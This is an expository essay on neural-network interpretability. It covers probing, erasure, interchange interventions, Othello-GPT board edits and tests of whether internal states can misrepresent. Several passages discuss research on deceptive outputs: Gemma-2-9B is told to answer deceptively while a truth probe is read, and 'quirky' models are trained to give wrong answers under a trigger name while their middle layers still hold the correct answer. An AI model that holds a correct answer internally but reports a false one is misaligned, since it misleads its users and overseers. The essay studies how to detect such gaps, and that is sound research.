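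In the rope case, the choice seems obvious because the report comes from the person who made the mistake. The equivalent of that person in a network is the network's own downstream part. The paper's abstract mentions downstream functions, but its definition accepts any readout, including one with no counterpart in the network.

The recovery experiments use a readout of this kind, which searches for the input that best explains the state. If the search works perfectly and no two inputs produce the same state, an undistorted state always represents the input that caused it. Under this readout, the state that a cow at night produces represents a cow at night, so the network has not misrepresented anything.

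## Intervention studies of whether the network uses what can be decoded

To find out whether a network uses some information, a researcher has to change that information and see whether the output changes. This is easy in the two-unit network, where setting v to 0 changes no answers and setting u to 0 cuts the number of correct answers from 90 to 50.

Real networks are harder to test because a property is rarely confined to one unit. The researcher has to find the part of the state that carries the property and choose how to change it. The main options are to erase the property, swap in the state from another input, or push the state in a chosen direction.

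### Erasing a property

A layer's state is a list of numbers, so we can treat it as a point in a space with one dimension for each unit. A linear probe's weights define a direction in that space. Moving the state along this direction raises the probe's weighted sum, and moving it at right angles leaves the sum unchanged. To erase what the probe reads, a researcher removes the part of the state that lies along the direction. If h is the state and w is the direction, scaled to length 1, the new state is

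h′ = h − (h · w)w

where h · w measures how far the state extends along w. For the new state this is always 0, so the probe can no longer tell horses from cows.

Even after a probe's direction is removed from the network's states, a second probe trained on those states may still succeed, because the network can carry the same property in several directions. In *Amnesic Probing* (2021), Yanai Elazar and colleagues therefore trained a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this on what was left until no linear probe did better than guessing. They then ran the rest of the network from the erased state. Since removing many directions damages almost any state, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison.

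They applied this to BERT, which predicts missing words. Erasing information about parts of speech made its predictions much worse, whereas erasing information about where phrases begin and end made almost no difference, although probes could detect both. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that a probe's accuracy need not reflect how much the model uses the information.

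In the two-unit network, the first probe for "horse" puts all its weight on v, so the first round removes v and leaves the score unchanged. The second probe must use u, and removing u cuts the score to 50. Anyone who stopped after one round would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use information about horses.

### Swapping in a state from another input

Atticus Geiger and colleagues (2021) developed a more specific test, the interchange intervention, to check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher thinks it starts by adding the first two and storing the result in a certain group of units. The researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3 and on 4, 5, 6. They then run it on 1, 2, 3 again, but replace the group's state with its state from the 4, 5, 6 run. If the hypothesis is right, the group now stores 9 instead of 3, and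 the output should be 9 + 3 = 12. An output of 6 would suggest that the network does not use the group, and an output of 15 would suggest that the group stores the sum of all three numbers.

The proportion of swaps that produce the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy. If it is high for every intermediate step, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it is a simpler description that correctly predicts both what the network outputs without intervention and what happens when someone changes its internal states.

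This test is stricter than erasure, because a damaged network could produce a wrong answer for many reasons but would rarely produce 12. The network also produces the group's new state for some input, though perhaps never together with the rest of its state.

### Editing the board in Othello-GPT

A researcher can also edit a state without a second input, by adding a multiple of the probe's direction to it. The best-known experiments of this kind use the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the discs' current colours.

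Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was only a list of squares in the order of play, and the model learned to predict the next square. It never received the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of a disc. On new games its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memory cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the training data left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

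They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time, not much better than their error rate of roughly 27% on an untrained network. Probes with a hidden layer were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, against about 26% on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) raises the worry that such a probe might have computed the board itself. The result for the untrained network partly answers this, since the same kind of probe could not work out the board from that network's states.

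Li and colleagues got better evidence that their Othello model uses the decoded board by editing its internal state. For example, they chose a square with a white disc and adjusted the state in small steps until the probe decoded a black disc there. If the edited board had N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves missed. Judged against the edited board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

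The researchers repeated this with 1,000 boards that no sequence of legal moves could produce, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. No game in the training data could have led to these boards, so the model could not have learned which moves follow them. Its later layers must have worked out legal moves from the contents of the squares.

### Why the linear probes failed

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the linear probes had failed because they were trained to find the wrong property. To predict a legal move, the model needs to track which discs belong to the player about to move, not which are black. With squares labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", a linear probe was right 99.6% of the time in the best layer, compared with about 75% for black, white and empty. A disc is black if it is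 "mine" on black's turn or "yours" on white's turn, and a linear probe cannot detect such an either-or condition.

This also made the edits simpler. Nanda and colleagues changed a disc's owner by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the model's internal state at every layer, which reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Removing a disc by adding the "empty" direction reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02. A linear probe is too simple to compute which discs have changed colour, so these results largely remove the worry that the probe, rather than the model, was computing the board state.

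Both teams had to edit several layers. Each layer of such a model adds its results to a running total, and it can also read the states that earlier moves produced. Editing the latest state at one layer doesn't change those earlier states, and later layers can use them to restore the original board. In one game, Li and colleagues changed the disc on square C4 at the fifth layer, and the sixth layer changed it back. The change lasted only after they repeated it at later layers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares the running total to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from. It also notes that editing a single layer had a smaller effect.

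Late in the game, the model's predictions depend less clearly on the board. From about move 30, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Few empty squares remain by then, and nearly all of them may be legal moves, so the model might need only simpler rules, such as checking whether a square is empty and what surrounds it. Yet editing the model's representation of the board still reduced the errors from 1.99 to 0.11. An edit can therefore control an output that the network would normally produce partly in another way. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one mechanism for predicting moves, or that it makes a rough prediction in early layers and then refines it using the board.

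### Later tests of Othello-GPT

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, and that the features they learned were very similar. They consider this much stronger evidence than the earlier studies had provided. It is stronger evidence that the result does not depend on one model, but it does not show that any of the models uses these features, so the edits remain the main evidence for use.

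A probe can also get many squares right without tracking the board properly, because the list of moves shows who placed each disc and some discs never change colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how much of the board can be predicted by assuming that no disc ever changes colour, and counted only what the probes added to this. By this measure, the claim that Othello-GPT tracks the board was best supported when the squares were labelled by player instead of by colour.

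*MetaOthello* (2026) trained models on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. Editing a model's state during one game with a probe from another worked nearly as well as using the probe for that game, so the models had apparently learned one way of encoding the board and used it for several games. The researchers made each edit at all eight layers, as Nanda and colleagues had done. This gives the model little chance to correct the board, so the experiment is a better test of whether the edit can control the output than of how much the model normally relies on that part of its state.

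Even so, Othello-GPT is probably the clearest case of a network using something that a probe can decode. The edits made the network predict the moves that are legal on the edited board, rather than just disrupting the output.

### Features that a probe reads and features that a model uses

In larger models, a probe's direction may affect the output while most of what the probe relies on does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that distinguishes true statements from false ones in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". The probe ranked a true statement above a false one 98% of the time.

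One study used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's state into 16,384 features. It ranked them by how closely their directions matched the probe's and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to a small change in each feature. Only 22 features were in the top 200 of both rankings.

The researchers then removed different sets of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. Removing 54 shared features, which ranked high on both measures, changed 27% of answers. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so it had not simply broken down.

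The difference was smaller in other comparisons. Intervening on 16 shared features changed 13% of answers. In five repetitions with sets of 23 features, the averages were 10.5% for shared features, 5.9% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. The researchers chose the shared features partly because the answer was sensitive to them, so some difference was to be expected. But sensitivity can't fully explain the difference, because the 16 features that ranked highest for sensitivity alone changed only 5.4% of answers.

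The title also overstates the result. Removing the probe's entire direction changed 18% of answers, so what the probe read did affect the model's behaviour. But the probe's weights were a poor guide to which features were responsible. It was better to choose features by how active they were as well as by their direction. Intervening on sixteen features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers, almost as many as removing the whole direction.

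It is also unclear what the shared features do. When Tiwari and colleagues removed 16 of them and tested the model on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False", only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The removal made the model more likely to answer "False", whether or not that was correct.

### A perfect probe at every layer

Probes can also fail to show where in a network a computation happens. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, studied models trained on both images and text. For Chameleon-7B, they computed the direction that separates its average representation of text from its average representation of images, then removed this direction while the model worked on text-only problems.

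Removing the direction at layer 5 reduced accuracy by 27.6 percentage points on navigation problems, which involve instructions such as moving forward and turning left, but raised it by 5.6 points on logic problems with "and", "or" and "not". Removing any of 101 random directions did not have a comparable effect. Removing the same direction from LLaMA-7B, a similar model not trained on images, reduced accuracy on the navigation problems by only 2 points.

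A probe trained on the full state did not distinguish layer 5 from the others, since it could tell navigation problems from logic problems with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two kinds of problem use different words, so a probe can tell them apart at any depth without detecting anything about space. A narrower probe, which could read only the direction they had removed, was 100% accurate at layer 5, but it also averaged 98% from layer 7 to layer 15.

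The full probe detected a difference in vocabulary, so its success doesn't clearly show that the model has spatial information it fails to use. The experiment on BAGEL, a model with separate routes for understanding and generating images, tests this more directly because the researchers read and removed the same direction. A probe that read only the direction for the understanding route was right 73% of the time in a late layer, but removing that direction did not harm performance on spatial problems more than on logic problems. Removing the direction for the generation route harmed performance more on spatial problems.

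An intervention may fail only because the researcher chose the wrong direction. In the larger Chameleon-30B, Zhang and colleagues first computed the direction without using real images, and removing it had no selective effect at any layer or strength they tried. When they recomputed it from real images, removing it damaged spatial reasoning about as selectively as in the smaller model.

### When readable states start to affect the output

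Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, asked whether information becomes readable in a network before it begins to affect the network's behaviour. The study used Pythia, a set of language models saved at many stages of training, and tested six sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), at eight of those stages. At every size, probes could read the target information almost perfectly from the earliest stage tested, after 1,000 training steps.

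Xun then added the probe's direction to the state at one layer and measured whether this made the right answer more likely. In 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training stage, the effect was no larger than that of random directions. In four, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the right answer less likely. In one, the largest model after 8,000 steps, it made the right answer more likely, but that effect was gone by 16,000 steps. About two of the 48 effects would probably have counted as larger than those of random directions by chance.

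Xun did not find that internal representations become causal in any lasting way, although the paper's subtitle says that they "Become Readable Before They Become Causal". In the fully trained models, the intervention had no detectable effect at any size. Xun also repeated the study on two models from another family and scored the replication as weak under rules fixed in advance.

The result shows that a probe's direction can be a poor way to control a model, but it is much weaker evidence that the models did not use the information. Xun edited a single layer, whereas the edits to Othello-GPT worked well only across several layers. The largest effect in the study was also smaller than the measurement noise in the two largest models, so small effects in those models would have gone unnoticed. Xun replies that he kept the test simple to make it comparable across models, and that stronger pushes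 in the same direction did not help.

Noise also gives us reason to expect that the best direction for decoding a property will be a bad direction for changing it. Kriegeskorte and Douglas showed that a probe may give a large weight to a unit that carries only noise, because this cancels the same noise in other units. Moving the network's state along the probe's direction therefore changes that unit too, although it has nothing to do with the property.

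### What else an intervention changes

Harding's account of representation calls for idealised interventions, which change the information about one property and nothing else. Real interventions often change other things too. When Zhang and colleagues removed 16 directions from BAGEL's understanding route, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on spatial problems and by 32.3 points on the control problems. The direction for the generation route seemed specific to spatial reasoning in the main experiment, but removing it at the same strength also cut accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems by 53.6 points.

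Erasure can also add information, as it does in the two-unit network. To erase "cow at night", a researcher would remove the direction of its probe, which computes u minus v. This replaces each unit's value with the average of the two, (u + v)/2.

| Photographs | u and v before | u and v after |
|---|---|---|
| Horses | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Cows by day | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Cows at night | 1, 0 | ½, ½ |

No linear probe can now pick out the cows at night better than by guessing, but a nonlinear one can, since they are the only photographs for which u is ½. Because u never had this value before, training did not determine how the downstream part responds to it. If the downstream part happens to treat ½ as closer to 0, it will output "cow" and all ten errors will disappear. No connection runs from v to the output, but the erasure copied information from v into u. The researcher might wrongly conclude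 that the network had been using v, since a change along a direction that involves v altered its answers.

Interventions can also make a state look less important than it is, because the rest of the network may compensate. Hu and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed an attention head, a part of a language model that carries information from one word to another. Later parts of the model made up for some of the loss, by amounts that varied with the input. Hu and colleagues also describe an experiment in which researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain in mice, during a delay when the animals were preparing a movement. The pattern of activity soon recovered. When the researchers silenced both sides, it did not recover before the delay ended. Silencing only one side at a time would have suggested that neither was needed.

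The opposite mistake is also possible, because an abrupt change can disrupt parts that normally work. When researchers suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once, but if they destroy the region permanently, the song recovers. So the size of an effect depends on how the rest of the system responds, as well as on what the altered part was doing.

### How a flexible mapping can match any algorithm

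Before an interchange intervention, the researcher needs a mapping between each variable in the algorithm and a part of the network's state. Most researchers use linear mappings, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them. This is a problem because, as Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), unrestricted mappings can match any network to any algorithm under mild assumptions.

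For example, suppose each of the 100 photographs produces a different state in an early layer of the two-unit network. A researcher proposes an absurd algorithm that checks whether the number of bright pixels is even, although nothing in the network counts bright pixels. The algorithm compares the result with a second yes-or-no value and outputs "horse" if they are the same. The second value is whatever makes the algorithm's output agree with the network's.

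But the researcher can write a table that pairs each state with values of the algorithm's two variables. To swap the answer about bright pixels, the researcher looks up the current state, changes that variable, and finds a state that the table lists for the new combination. The researcher can write the table so that this state always leads to the output the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds because of how the table was written.

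Sutter and colleagues also showed this in practice, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the correct next word is "Mary". With a flexible enough mapping, they obtained an interchange intervention accuracy of 100% on a language model with random weights, which could not do the task.

Researchers could test a mapping the way they test a powerful probe, by checking whether it does just as well on an untrained network. Restricting mappings to linear ones also helps, but this assumes that the network encodes its variables linearly. In Othello-GPT, that assumption is true for one description of the board but not for another. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction can't support claims about how a network works without an assumption about how networks encode information.

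### What a successful intervention leaves open

Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. An ablation may show that the output depends on a state without showing what the state contributes. They recommend stating what operation the state is supposed to perform, then predicting which later quantities should change, when, and which should stay the same. The Othello experiments come close to this, because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves each edit should add or remove. By contrast, removing Gemma's shared features changed many answers, but the features could carry the truth of a statement, a tendency to answer "True", or something else that usually accompanies one of these.

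More precise predictions do not determine whether a state can be wrong. Suppose a researcher replaces the value of u for one photograph in the two-unit network with its value for another, and repeats this for all 10,000 ordered pairs, including each photograph with itself. The output always follows the new value of u. If u means "horse", the output should be "horse" exactly when the photograph that supplied the new value shows a horse, and this prediction is right for 90% of the swaps. If u means "horse or cow at night", the prediction is right every time. The interchange test therefore favours the disjunction, on which u never makes a mistake, and the ten photographs that u gets wrong if it means "horse" become evidence against that reading.

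## Studies that test whether an internal state can be wrong

Swapping the value of u between photographs cannot show that u was ever wrong, because nobody compares the output with the right answer. To test for error, a researcher has to start with an input that the network gets wrong, change the state to what it should have been, and check whether the output improves. This is the core of the test that *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes for language models.

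### Three criteria for representing a property

Harding's main example is a hypothetical error by BERT. Suppose researchers have trained BERT to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". One explanation is that BERT represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation could be true or false, so there should be an experiment to test it.

In Harding's account, a network performs a task, which consists of a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. A state represents a property of the inputs if it meets three criteria:

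- Information: the state carries information about the property.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: the state could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property of some input.

Harding offers these criteria as building blocks that supporters of different theories can adapt, not as a complete theory of content. Harding includes misrepresentation because researchers want to explain a network's failures as well as its successes. Baker and colleagues also include error at their Level 3, where a misrepresentation is a state that causes the system to fail at its task. Their example is a visual hallucination, which makes someone respond to something that isn't there.

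### Probes as stand-ins for the rest of the network

Information is the easiest criterion to test. A state meets it if a researcher can train a probe whose average loss on new examples is below some threshold.

The other two criteria depend on how the downstream part of the network reads the state, which is much harder to find out. A researcher can follow every calculation in BERT without finding a step that outputs "noun" or "verb". Harding therefore uses probes as stand-ins for the downstream part. If every plausible probe reads "verb" from a state, Harding counts the downstream part as reading "verb" too.

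A plausible probe must be accurate and must work in a way that the downstream part could. Harding provisionally suggests that it should also be linear, and that no smaller probe of the same kind should do as well. Control tasks help too, because they can expose a probe that succeeds by memorising arbitrary tags for words, which the downstream part presumably doesn't do.

Harding then defines four conditions on an intervention. Let h be the original state, h′ the edited state, and g(h) the probabilities that a probe g assigns to the possible values of the property. H is the entropy of those probabilities. D(p ‖ q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probabilities q are from p and is zero only when p and q are the same.

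| Condition | Formula | Which probes must satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate | H(g(h′)) > H(g(h)) | Every plausible probe g for the property |
| Control | D(f(h) ‖ f(h′)) ≈ 0 | Every plausible probe f for any other property |
| Modify | D(q ‖ g(h′)) < D(q ‖ g(h)) | Every plausible probe g, for chosen probabilities q |
| Correct | D(p ‖ g(h′)) < D(p ‖ g(h)) | Every plausible probe g, where p is the truth |

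An edit meets the *ablate* condition if it makes the probes' predictions about the property less certain. It meets the *modify* condition if it moves those predictions towards a chosen answer, and the *correct* condition is the special case where that answer is true. In each case the edit must also meet the *control* condition, so that it changes only the probes' predictions about this property.

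To test whether a network uses information about a property, a researcher ablates that information on inputs the network gets right. The output should get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" 99% of the time and "are" 1%. Removing information about grammatical number should make the two words about equally likely. If the model instead switches to "was" 99% of the time and "were" 1%, its output may be worse, but the edit has disturbed tense, not number.

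To test for misrepresentation, the researcher edits the state to correct the property on inputs that the network gets wrong. If the correction improves the output in an expected way, the state misrepresented the property on that input. For "waltzes", the researcher would edit a state in BERT until part-of-speech probes gave "noun" a higher probability, while probes for other properties, such as the part of speech of "danced", kept their predictions. If BERT then assigned a higher probability to the sentence being grammatical, the state had misrepresented "waltzes". Repeating this at every layer would show where the mistake was.

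A single case of this kind is enough to meet the third criterion, which requires only that error be possible. Finding none is much less conclusive, because the network may have made no such mistakes on the inputs the researcher tried.

### Correcting the two-unit network

In the two-unit network, the best probe for u gives "cow" a probability of 1/6 when the photograph shows a cow at night, so its divergence from the truth is log₂ 6, about 2.58 bits. Setting u to 0 reduces the divergence to zero and changes the output from "horse" to "cow". Doing this for all ten cows at night raises the network's score from 90 to 100, so by this test u misrepresented them as horses.

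If the property is instead "horse or cow at night", u is already right about these ten photographs, so there is nothing to correct and the outputs remain wrong. Harding's test therefore gives a reason to prefer the reading "horse", whereas the swaps gave none. That reason depends on how we score the output. If the task were to separate daytime cows from everything else, the same edit would lower the score from 100 to 90.

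Even in this tiny network, we have to choose the probes carefully. A probe that reads v already gives the right answer for cows at night, so no edit can improve its answer. If v's probe counted as a plausible stand-in, no edit could meet the correct condition, and u would never misrepresent anything. We can exclude that probe because we know that no connection runs from v to the output, which a researcher would rarely know in advance about a state in a large network.

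### Causing an error and correcting one

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) sets out conditions under which a state in a language model would resemble a belief. It calls Harding's third criterion redundant with the second for that purpose. Its test of use already shows that a state can be false, because it involves switching whether the state represents a sentence as true or false, then checking that the model's behaviour gets worse.

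But making a true state false is a different experiment from correcting a false one. If we set u to 1 for a daytime cow, the network outputs "horse", which shows that u controls the output but doesn't explain any error the network makes by itself. Only correcting a false state explains such an error, because that experiment starts from an actual failure and traces it to a state.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, go further in merging the two criteria. They paraphrase Harding's third criterion as requiring that a researcher can make the model more likely to mistake the input for one that has a property by copying information about that property into a state. They summarize this informally as representations that "can be causally intervened on".

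This summary leaves out the idea of being wrong. We can intervene on anything that affects an output, including the firing pin in Ramsey's rifle. If someone pushes the pin by hand, the rifle fires although nobody has pulled the trigger, but the pin has not made a mistake. The longer version mentions a mistake but doesn't explain what makes the output mistaken. Copying u = 1 from a run on a horse into a run on a daytime cow would pass their test whether u meant "horse", "horse or cow at night" or just "output the word horse".

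### Repairing a network's grammar

An experiment in *Under the Hood* (Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues, 2018) comes close to the correction that Harding describes. It tested whether an LSTM matched verbs to their subjects. An LSTM is an older kind of language model that processes one word at a time and updates a running state. In a sentence such as "The dog near the cars barks", the model has to retain the information that "dog" is singular while it processes the plural word "cars".

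The model preferred the right verb form in 78.1% of ordinary test sentences and in 70.7% of nonsense sentences with the same grammar. To find out what went wrong in the rest, the researchers trained probes to read singular or plural from the model's states. In one part of the second layer, the probes were 91% accurate on sentences the model got right and 65% accurate on those it got wrong.

The difference appeared as soon as the model had read the subject. In the failed sentences, the probes' accuracy fell further at the word in the middle, dropping below the 50% expected from guessing. Giulianelli and colleagues say that the states no longer contained information about number. But a probe that is reliably worse than guessing gives the opposite answer more often than the right one, so many of these states probably looked like the states for a subject of the wrong number, which would make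 them misrepresentations.

The researchers then edited the model's states just after it had read the subject, shifting each one in the direction that reduced the probe's loss for the correct number. The model then read the rest of the sentence as usual. The edit greatly increased the model's accuracy.

The result is good evidence that faulty states caused some of the errors. The edit came several words before the verb, so the model still had to carry the corrected information through the rest of the sentence. But the researchers did not check that the edit left other properties unchanged, and as Harding points out, this way of editing does nothing to prevent such changes.

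### Inserted characters that disturb a count

Researchers at Anthropic found a way to cause errors in an internal state whose role they understood well. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the company's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line in text with a fixed line width. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains, although its input is a series of numbers that stand for whole words or parts of words.

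A linear probe accounted for 98.5% of the variation in the character count. Six dimensions captured 95% of the differences between the model's average states for each count from 1 to 150. Within these dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve, so similar counts have similar states. The count is approximate, as probes predicting the exact number were typically off by about five characters.

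Removing these dimensions from the model's state had a large effect only where the next symbol was a line break. The researchers also edited the count directly. In their main example, the last line had 42 characters and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. Subtracting the average state for 42 and adding the average state for another count changed whether the model started a new line. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, a study of a much smaller model, removing the count had no effect early in training but began to matter as the curve formed.

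Gurnee and colleagues then looked for something like a visual illusion. To count characters, some of the model's attention heads attend to the previous line break. In some texts, these heads instead attend to "@@", a marker used in programmers' records of changes to a file, where a line's length may need to be measured from the marker. When the researchers inserted "@@" into the prose of the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted a line break.

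Most other pairs of characters had a much smaller effect. The model originally gave the line break a probability of 0.79. When the researchers inserted one of 180 different pairs, the line break usually remained the top prediction. The few pairs that disrupted it strongly mostly looked like symbols from computer code, such as ">>" and "||". Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads also tended to lower the line break's probability more.

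The illusion also worked when the researchers asked the model which of two lines was shorter. If the text after "@@" was longer than the other line, the model chose the other line. So it seems to have measured the line from "@@", as it would in a record of changes.

This is most of what Harding's test requires. The researchers knew the true count, could edit the model's count, and had found inputs that disturbed it. But they made their edits on the original text and did not correct the model's count in the disturbed text. To complete the test, they would need to insert "@@", restore the average state for the true count, and check whether the probability of a line break returned to about 0.79. Without that experiment, they can't rule out that the inserted symbols might have disrupted the prediction partly through something other than the count.

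Even a successful repair would not settle what the state represents. It might represent the number of characters since the last line break, in which case "@@" makes it wrong. It might instead represent the number of characters since the last place where counting should start, which depends on the kind of text. One could then argue that the model counted correctly but misjudged the kind of text.

### Models trained to give wrong answers

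A model can give a wrong output without its internal state being wrong. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* by training models to make systematic mistakes. They trained each of eight language models separately on each of 12 sets of true-or-false questions, which gave 96 "quirky" models. Training rewarded the correct answer when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and a particular kind of error when it contained "Bob". In addition problems with "Bob" in the prompt, for example, training rewarded the model for accepting a sum only if its first digit was one too high, as in 23 + 45 = 78.

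Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. On Alice's questions, the model's answer was the same as the correct answer, so a probe could have learned to read either. The two answers differed on Bob's questions, where probes on middle layers mostly read the correct one. Which answer a probe would read was less predictable in later layers.

The researchers compared each probe with two reference probes, one trained to read Alice's correct answers and one trained to read Bob's. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true statement above a false one. The best method recovered 89% of the difference between the two reference scores. When the probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest, the best method recovered 75% of the difference, scoring about 0.79 compared with 0.53 for Bob's reference probe and 0.87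 for Alice's.

The middle layers still carried the correct answer when the model gave Bob's. Probes could decode that answer from these layers, so there was little in them to correct. The errors arose later, when the model turned what it had computed into the answer Bob would give.

Mallen and colleagues read the models' states but did not edit them, so their experiment does not show whether the models used the correct answer to work out Bob's. This seems likely for some rules, since one way to get a sum whose first digit is one too high is to find the true sum and then raise that digit. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats the experiments with recurrent networks, which, like the LSTM, carry a running state from word to word. *Split Personality Training* (2026) pursues the same goal without an outside probe, by training a second personality inside the model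 to report information the model holds.

### Correct states and incorrect answers

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) studies models that were not trained to make mistakes. It uses questions about cause and effect in which the prompt contradicts common sense. One prompt describes a world where smoking prevents lung cancer, and the model has to answer according to the prompt. Ding and Zhang trained a linear probe on questions that agreed with common sense, then tested it on 80 that did not.

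The probe was right at least 96.9% of the time for each of eight models, but the models' own yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time. Larger models didn't answer noticeably better than smaller ones. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored at least 30 percentage points lower than those trained on the correct labels, so memorising does not explain the result.

Two further tests suggest that the errors arose when the models turned their states into answers. Ding and Zhang passed the states from earlier layers directly to the final step that produces the next word, and the result was right only 50% to 58% of the time. Those states contained the information, but not yet in a form that this step could use. Ding and Zhang also changed the question format for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The model was right 26.3% of the time when it had to answer "Yes" or "No", and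 98.8% of the time when it had to choose between two causal arrows labelled A and B.

The models are therefore a little like the two-unit network, in which v has the right answer but the output depends on u. But Ding and Zhang found evidence that the Qwen model does use the direction the probe reads. They compared its predictions for pairs of questions that swapped cause and effect. Removing the direction reduced the difference between the predictions by 96.3%, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. This test covered only 30 pairs of questions, all of them consistent with common sense, so it doesn't show that the model uses the direction when the prompt contradicts common sense, which is when the model makes its mistakes.

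Ding and Zhang then tried to correct the wrong answers. Pushing the state along this direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points. When they instead replaced the model's whole state with its state for a similar question that agreed with common sense, they corrected 57.1% of the 42 wrong answers.

This evidence is weaker than it may appear. All 42 answers were wrong and there were only two possible answers, so choosing at random would have corrected about 21 of them. The replacement corrected 24, which is more than inserting a random state did but only slightly better than chance. And since it replaced the whole state, we can't tell which of the changes mattered.

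Ding and Zhang also point out that the label their probe learned was partly mixed up with the format of the question. A probe trained on one wording of the questions averaged only 67% accuracy on another. So the states contained a usable clue to the right answer, but it's less clear that they contained a general representation of what causes what.

*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) found a similar gap in a medical setting. A probe on a Qwen model's states ranked hazardous cases above harmless ones 98.2% of the time, but the model missed 79 of 144 hazards. The paper describes this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and behaviour. That figure appears to be the probe's ranking score minus the share of hazards the model caught (about 45%), although the two are different measures.

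The researchers tried four ways of using the model's internal states to correct its answers. The best one corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards, but caused the model to miss 4 of the 65 it had caught. Another method adjusted 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, and corrected none of the missed hazards.

On Harding's definition, neither study shows that a state misrepresented the property the probe read, because the probe already gave the right answer in most of the failed cases. But the definition depends on how the downstream part reads the state, and the probe may read it differently. Another part of the same state could have carried the wrong answer and controlled the output, as u does.

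### Correcting a state or pushing the answer

An edit can improve an output without correcting any mistake about the property in question. Near the end of a network, a state may contain little more than the answer the network is about to give. If a researcher edits such a state in BERT and the model then classifies the "waltzes" sentence as acceptable, the edit may only have pushed the output towards "grammatical".

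One could distinguish these explanations with a sentence for which the correction should have the opposite effect. "John ballads across the room" is ungrammatical because it has no verb. If BERT accepts it because it misrepresents "ballads" as a verb, changing the state towards "noun" should make BERT reject the sentence. An edit that only pushed the state towards "grammatical" would not. Giulianelli and colleagues' correction is less likely to be an edit of that kind, because it moved some states towards singular and others towards plural.

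Ding and Zhang's experiment is much more open to the objection that the replacement simply supplied a different answer. They made the replacement at or next to the last of the model's 28 layers, where the copied state probably already contained the answer to the other question. Harding's more general objection to copying states between inputs is that the researcher has to assume the copied state is correct, which is what a test for misrepresentation is supposed to determine.

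When a researcher edits an earlier layer, the layers that follow may undo the change, as they did in Othello-GPT, or respond to it in odd ways. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that an edited state may be unlike any that real inputs produce. Such a state can activate pathways that the network doesn't normally use, and the output may seem to confirm the researcher's hypothesis by accident. Harding suggests checking the model's provisional prediction after each later layer, not only the final output.

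### Properties that cannot be separated

The control condition requires an edit to leave every other property unchanged, and no experiment can check them all. Harding recommends choosing the properties that could plausibly explain the output and training a probe for each. The researcher can then search for an edit that changes the target property, while penalising any change in the other probes' outputs. Random edits of the same size show how much change to expect by chance.

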